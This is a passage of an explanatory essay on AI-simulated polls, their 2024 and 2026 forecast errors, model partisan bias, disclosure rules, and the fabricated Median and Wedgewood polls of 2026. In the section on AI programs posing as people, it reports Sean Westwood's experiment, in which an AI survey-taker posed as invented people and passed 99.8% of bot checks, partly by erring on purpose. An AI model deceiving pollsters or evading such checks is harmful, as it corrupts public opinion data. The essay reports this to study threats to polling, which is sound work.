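Aaru also had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin on the day before the vote, and she lost all four. Forecasts tend to miss in the same direction across states, so this is closer to one mistake than to four. Human polls were not much better. In the averages that Pasek and colleagues calculated for the last two weeks of the campaign, Harris led by 1.0 point in Michigan and 0.7 in Wisconsin, was tied in Pennsylvania, and trailed by 0.6 in Nevada. Aaru feeds its agents news, and the news in those weeks was full of polls, so its forecast may have reproduced their error. Aaru has not published enough to show whether it did.

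A better test came in 2026, when Verasight finalised its simulated forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. The forecasts missed by somewhat more than the same day's polling averages. They leaned 5.7 points too far towards the Republicans, compared with 3.8 for the averages, and picked 9 of the 14 winners, compared with 10. The one-race difference means nothing, but the lean is more informative. Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 result, so it may have repeated the human pollsters' mistake about who would turn out. The simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to infer from party and past behaviour.

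Neither example shows how well a simulation could do with more money and better data. But in both elections the simulation erred in the same direction as the polls, as one would expect if it learned from them or relied on the same assumptions.

### Whether the models lean left

Wynton Hall claimed in Breitbart that language models lean left because of their training data. That cannot explain why polls of real people understated Trump's support from 2016 to 2024, but it could still be a good reason to distrust simulated polls.

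The study by Parikh and colleagues seems at first to support Hall. According to its abstract, the models' predictions overstated Harris's favourability, the share of voters with a favourable opinion of her, by "10–40%", meaning percentage points. In real polls, opinion of Harris was almost evenly divided. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, and predictions from GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models of the time, were well above 80%.

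The errors on Trump were smaller and went in both directions. The models typically put his favourability 5 to 8 points lower than the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls did. They put it higher than the other three polls in the study did, by 10 to 15 points in the case of ABC and Ipsos. A model that was simply biased towards Democrats should have consistently underestimated his favourability.

Models might also overestimate how favourably people see politicians in general. Silver Bulletin mentions research in which they seriously overestimated favourability for both Trump and Harris, and the pollster John Hagner had heard that simulated voters were not negative enough. This bias could combine with a left-wing lean. If the first added 7 points to both candidates' ratings, and the second added 7 to Harris's and took 7 from Trump's, Harris's rating would be 14 points too high and Trump's would be correct.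 These numbers are only illustrative, but the combination resembles the results better than either bias does alone.

Parikh and colleagues add that the models had a decade of writing about Trump to learn from, but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. They also warn that the study measures how models represent public opinion, not the models' own political leanings. They cite work by a team led by Yujin Potter that found systematic partisan leanings in models. That finding is relevant to Hall's claim, but a model with left-wing leanings could in principle still describe conservative voters accurately.

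The study is limited evidence about silicon sampling because its models are old and did not simulate individual voters. It also measured favourability, and people quite often vote for a candidate they dislike. Its benchmarks were five ordinary pre-election polls with different populations, though the paper in places calls them exit polls.

Verasight's 2026 forecasts, made with OpenAI's much newer GPT-6, leaned towards the Republicans, so a buyer can't assume that a simulated poll is too Democratic and adjust it accordingly. The forecasts don't refute Hall, because a larger error about turnout could have hidden a leftward lean in the model. Hall is probably right that many models represent conservatives less well, and Kennedy describes the research the same way, but the size of the resulting error, and sometimes its direction, depends on the question and on how the company built its sample.

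### AI programs that pose as people

Readers easily confuse silicon sampling with the danger Kennedy described, of people using AI to fake answers to ordinary surveys. Fake respondents deceive the pollster, whereas a company using silicon sampling knows its respondents are simulated, even if the public doesn't. Five days before the midterms, Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, named both fake respondents and synthetic surveys among the reasons for caution.

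Pollsters have long tried to catch bots with trick questions, such as asking people to quote the constitution word for word, which a machine can do but almost no human can. Such questions no longer work well. The Economist's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* describes an experiment by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who built an AI program to take surveys as any of 6,000 invented people. It passed 99.8% of the usual checks, partly by getting things wrong on purpose. It was also easy to steer: when Westwood told it never to say anything negative about China, it named Russia as America's greatest military threat 88% of the time.

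A few fake respondents can change which candidate leads in a close poll. In seven national polls before the 2024 election, each with about 1,600 people, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead.

The experiment shows that AI can get into a survey, but not how often it does. Silver Bulletin says the evidence conflicts on both how common AI agents are in online panels and how well the filters work. The risk varies between pollsters. A company with its own panel can follow its members over time and remove suspicious ones, while a company that buys respondents from middlemen has much less control. Panels that people can join only by invitation, such as Pew Research Center's, are largely protected.

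Fake respondents are a poor explanation for why polls understated Trump's support. In a tied poll of 1,600 people, it would take about 41 fake respondents, all backing Harris, to produce the 2.5-point error of 2024. Someone who runs bots to collect gift cards has no reason to make them all back the same candidate. If bots had caused the error, polls that used opt-in panels should also have done worse than those that called people from voter lists. Pasek and colleagues found no consistent difference, and where the two types differed, the voter-list polls did slightly worse.

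Real people also use AI to answer surveys, a milder form of the problem that filters are unlikely to solve. The Economist reports research in which more than a third of survey respondents admitted to using AI on open-ended questions, which ask for answers in their own words. Some may have used a chatbot only to tidy up what they already thought. Others may have pasted in an opinion they didn't have before they were asked, and pollsters have no good way to tell the difference.

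## What readers should be told, and the fabricated polls of 2026

The parties come closest to agreement on disclosure. Gallup and Echo Group both reject presenting simulated answers as human opinion, and even Heartland Forward partly disclosed its method. A label alone would probably not satisfy Weatherby and Recht, but it would tell readers that the answers were simulated.

### What the professional codes require

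AAPOR, the pollsters' professional body, amended its rules in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings, reserves "poll" and "survey" for work that relies mainly on human answers, and rules out both words for data that AI created. Researchers who publish AI-generated answers must identify them and explain how they were generated and validated. If they mix people and AI, as the Public Sentiment Institute did, they must make clear that not every participant was human.

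Researchers must also report the number of human responses, an item that AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) repeats. For a pure silicon sample, that number is zero, so readers could learn from this item alone that no people were surveyed.

AAPOR was working on these rules before the essay appeared. A marginal comment in its March draft, *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), explains that AI-generated content is becoming more common and that readers need to know where responses come from. Before the vote, AAPOR told members in its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) that researchers would have to explain how they created artificial samples.

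The code requires researchers who use AI to sort answers into categories to name the software, but it does not as explicitly require them to name the model that generates the answers. A conscientious researcher would name the model anyway when describing the method, and the requirement to disclose instructions to chatbots arguably covers the prompt. But the code should list the model's name as a separate item, because the choice of model made a large difference in Verasight's first test.

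Market researchers have similar rules. ESOMAR, an association with members in more than 130 countries, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the 2025 version requires researchers to tell the public if they used synthetic data, and to disclose the extent of human oversight. The American trade body's guidance, Insights Association's *Code in Action*, is looser. Unlike AAPOR's rule about the word "poll", it includes an exception. It tells researchers not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human responses "without appropriate validation", so a seller satisfied with its own tests could still do so.

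None of these codes binds journalists, but the New York Times leaves a poll out of its collection if the pollster doesn't provide basic information about the method and who was behind the poll. Will Davis, the paper's director of election data analytics, described this standard in *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. No newsroom rule specifically for simulated respondents was publicly known as of December 2026.

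### The Axios sentence under these rules

AAPOR's amendments came three months after the Axios line, so it would be unfair to accuse anyone of breaking them. They are still a useful standard for judging what readers got:

| Item in AAPOR's code | Corrected Axios sentence | Heartland Forward's topline sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI generated the answers | Implied by the description of Aaru | States that Aaru simulates individuals |
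| How AI generated them | Missing | Brief outline |
| Question wording | Missing | Missing |
| Number of human responses | Missing | Missing |
| Dates | Missing | Missing |
| How anyone checked the output | Missing | Only a claim of accuracy |

The original sentence didn't even include the description of Aaru. It did avoid the word "poll", which Heartland Forward used in the sheet's title, *Maternal Health Poll*.

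A newsletter has no room for everything in the table, but Axios could have said in about twenty words that Aaru interviewed nobody and that about 53% of simulated adults in its AI simulation trusted doctors. The model, the prompt and the question wording could then have gone in Heartland Forward's sheet. AAPOR asks researchers to put such details where readers don't have to follow several links to find them, as readers of Axios more or less had to.

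The sheet uses "respondents" alone for Aaru's simulated adults, which is unfair because most people will take the word to mean someone who responded. "Synthetic respondent" is tolerable as long as writers always keep the adjective.

### Median Strategies

In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies posted at least three polls online, covering the Los Angeles mayor's race and the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada. The Los Angeles poll showed Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and Bass shared it as evidence of "gaining momentum". On 17 August, Median admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it had made the results up, and called the exercise a social experiment. Three days later a 21-year-old graduate, Rahil Prakash, told The Guardian that he was responsible.

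The large aggregators had not carried Median's numbers. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, had asked where the firm got its list of voters and which vendor supplied part of the sample, but received no reply. Radcliffe told the Associated Press that Median could conceivably have come up with plausible answers, in which case the screening might have failed.

Several writers linked Median to AI. Berkemeyer's *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats*, in the conservative Daily Wire, says in its subheading that Prakash created the firm "alone with artificial intelligence". That could mean a chatbot wrote the website, the analysis or the figures. Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), an Axios article about synthetic content, included Median but did not report that AI had produced the numbers. There is no good evidence that it did. Even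 if a chatbot supplied the percentages, they would be a silicon sample only if it had answered in the role of many different voters.

Some people suspected Prakash of using the fake polls to try to move betting markets. But Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), citing two people who knew about his trades, reported that the betting company Kalshi had found no bets by him on the races in his fake polls. An employee of its competitor Polymarket said he did not appear to have an account there, although its overseas platform allows anonymous trading.

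### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls did give plausible answers when questioned. It appeared in June 2026 with a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary and kept publishing until October. When FiftyPlusOne asked who ran it, Wedgewood named two men, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of them had worked in polling. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Wedgewood also answered questions from The New York Times about its staff, sampling and funding. The Times cited about 15 of its polls. Newsweek, Politico and the cable channel MS NOW also used Wedgewood's polls.

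*FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes how the fabrication was discovered. After a tip, FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for the raw data from its latest poll, which covered the Mississippi Senate race. Wedgewood said it had conducted the poll through Pollfish, which recruits people through mobile apps and similar channels. FiftyPlusOne then paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews about the same race to see what a genuine file looks like.

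Two columns in Wedgewood's data file showed that it was fabricated, because they lacked patterns found in genuine Pollfish files. In a genuine file, about half of the respondents' identification numbers begin with a hyphen, and the interviews' serial numbers rise almost perfectly with the time of submission because Pollfish numbers interviews in order. Pollfish confirmed both patterns, and another pollster's data also had them.

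The sample also needed suspiciously little weighting. A cheap sample of people tapping through adverts on their phones should need a good deal. The design effect measures how much precision a poll loses by weighting. Dividing the number of interviews by it gives the size of an unweighted random sample with the same precision. Wedgewood's design effect was 1.18, so its 600 interviews would be equivalent to about 508. At 2.4, the figure for verified voters in a large academic survey from 2024, they would be equivalent to 250.

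On 20 October, before FiftyPlusOne's deadline for comment, Wedgewood publicly admitted the fabrication. It described its work as an experiment to expose weak vetting, though it had also taken donors' money for crowd-funded polls. FiftyPlusOne, the Times and Decision Desk HQ removed Wedgewood's polls from their averages. The detection method may not work as well again, because future forgers can read about the hyphens and avoid them.

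Nothing published establishes that AI produced Wedgewood's data. The two columns would look equally wrong whether a language model, a spreadsheet formula or a person had filled them in. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s FCC Chair Wants You To Know That the Polls Are ‘Fake’* (2026) described many of the year's fake polls as "seemingly created by AI", but gave no evidence.

AI did help spread the numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported on a project that had been putting voters' common questions to seven chatbots and search tools. Of 151,872 answers about 63 races, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll. That is only about one in 175, but many of the questions presumably had nothing to do with polls. Microsoft's Copilot quoted the polls most often, in 298 answers, and Google's Gemini least often, in 13. The tools mostly found the figures on aggregators'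 websites, including FiftyPlusOne's.

Wedgewood's fabricated polls are also awkward for simulated polling, because a company that has its agents read the news before answering could have fed them the false results without knowing it. FiftyPlusOne has a problem too, since its ban on AI respondents depends on pollsters being honest about their methods.

### What separates a simulation from a fraud

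The main difference is what the publisher claims to have done. When Smith reported Pew's tests of synthetic samples in September, the title told readers what the samples were. A simulation disclosed in this way doesn't deceive readers, even when its numbers are poor. A simulation is undisclosed if readers can't reasonably tell that the answers didn't come from people. The simulation in the original Axios line was undisclosed in this sense, though probably through carelessness.

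Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Median and Wedgewood said they had interviewed voters when they knew they had not. A company that knowingly sold an excellent simulation as 1,000 interviews would be doing much the same thing, even if every figure were right. ZeroHedge's word "fabrication" therefore fits Median and Wedgewood much better than it does Aaru.

Accuracy is a poor way to tell these cases apart. Median had Francesca Hong more than 20 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but Hong narrowly lost. Real polls had also consistently put Hong ahead by double digits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone inventing a poll can keep its numbers close to those of published polls, so that it is about as accurate as they are.

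Pollsters who interview real people can be dishonest too. Strength In Numbers reported that, in the same week Median confessed, a genuine pollster admitted to reassigning respondents' vote choices. Unlike weighting, this changes the answers themselves, so the published figure includes answers that respondents didn't give.

Accusations of polling fraud predate language models. In 2010 the left-leaning blog Daily Kos accused its own polling firm, Research 2000, of fraud.

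### How politicians used the scandals

Brendan Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations. On 6 September, he told Fox News that the FCC might soon remind broadcasters of their obligations "with respect to not airing fake polls". Hearn (2026), in *Carr Warns Broadcasters about Airing Fake Polls*, thought Carr may have had Median in mind.

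The warning became sharper on 21 October, the day after Wedgewood's admission. In a post on X, Carr (2026) complained of "entirely Fake Polls and Suppression Polls" and told broadcasters that airing them could breach the rules on news distortion and hoaxes. Carr's objection to polls that lack a "scientific, accurate, or even real basis" covers three different faults. Wedgewood's polls had no real basis, but an honest poll can be inaccurate, and a station cannot know that until the votes are counted.

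The threat was also poorly suited to the Wedgewood case. The Times, Newsweek and Politico aren't broadcasters, and the FCC's news distortion policy does not cover cable channels such as MS NOW. Some licensed stations may have repeated the numbers, but they were not the main way the numbers spread.

Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, replied that pollsters who deliberately mislead the public should answer for it, but that the rules don't apply to a station that reports polls in good faith. Two days after the post, she urged stations to resist, according to *Lone FCC Democrat Urges Broadcasters to Push Back on Brendan Carr's Threats* (Bryant, 2026). Her distinction between a wrong poll and a fake one is the more useful of the two positions, and it would protect Axios as well as a television station.

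Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made no such distinction and told supporters to "IGNORE THE POLLS". He was right that the polls were inaccurate, but they overestimated Republican support.

Conservative commentators also connected the episode to wider doubts about polling. The Washington Examiner's *How fake polling could upend the midterm elections* said that Median had done exactly what many sceptics believe normal pollsters do. Ransom (2026), in *Polling's credibility problem just got worse thanks to these fake surveys*, treated the episode as part of a longer decline and described Median as "tied to several progressive candidates". Median's numbers did make Hong, a socialist, look stronger, but in Los Angeles they favoured Bass over a more left-wing challenger, and there is no sign that any of the candidates were involved in producing them.

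Headlines deserve some of the blame. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies argued that journalists were wrong to call Median a pollster. A headline like "Pollster admits faking polls" sounds like a confession from the polling industry, when in fact a graduate had posted invented numbers.

### Whether people trust polls less

Weatherby and Recht predicted that simulated figures would breed distrust once they circulated. The scandals only weakly support this, because they involved invented polls rather than simulated ones. They do show how it could happen. A few false numbers get into respectable places, and people who want to dismiss polls in general then have a real example to cite. But Johnson and the conservative commentators had little trust in polls to begin with.

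As of December 2026, no known survey had measured trust in polls both before and after either scandal. Greene wrote that Wedgewood's announcement had shaken trust in polling, which is a reporter's judgement and may well be right. Even a measured fall in trust would be hard to attribute to the scandals, because real polls had just missed badly in the Michigan and Wisconsin primaries, a federal official was calling polls fake, and the midterm polls then missed as well.

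Such a survey would also face nonresponse bias, because people who distrust polls are presumably less willing to answer them. Suppose 60% of the public trusts polls, and 4% of those people answer a pollster's call, compared with 2% of everyone else. The poll will show 75% trust. Now suppose real trust drops to 50%, and sceptics become warier, so that only 1.3% of them answer. The poll will still show about 75%, so the pollster will report no change.

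An experiment would avoid part of this problem. Researchers could show randomly chosen participants a news story containing a simulated poll, tell them afterwards that it was simulated, and then ask how much they believe an ordinary poll on another subject. A second group would see the same story with a human poll. Both groups would be willing to take a survey, so the comparison would be fair, but researchers would learn little about people who had already stopped answering.
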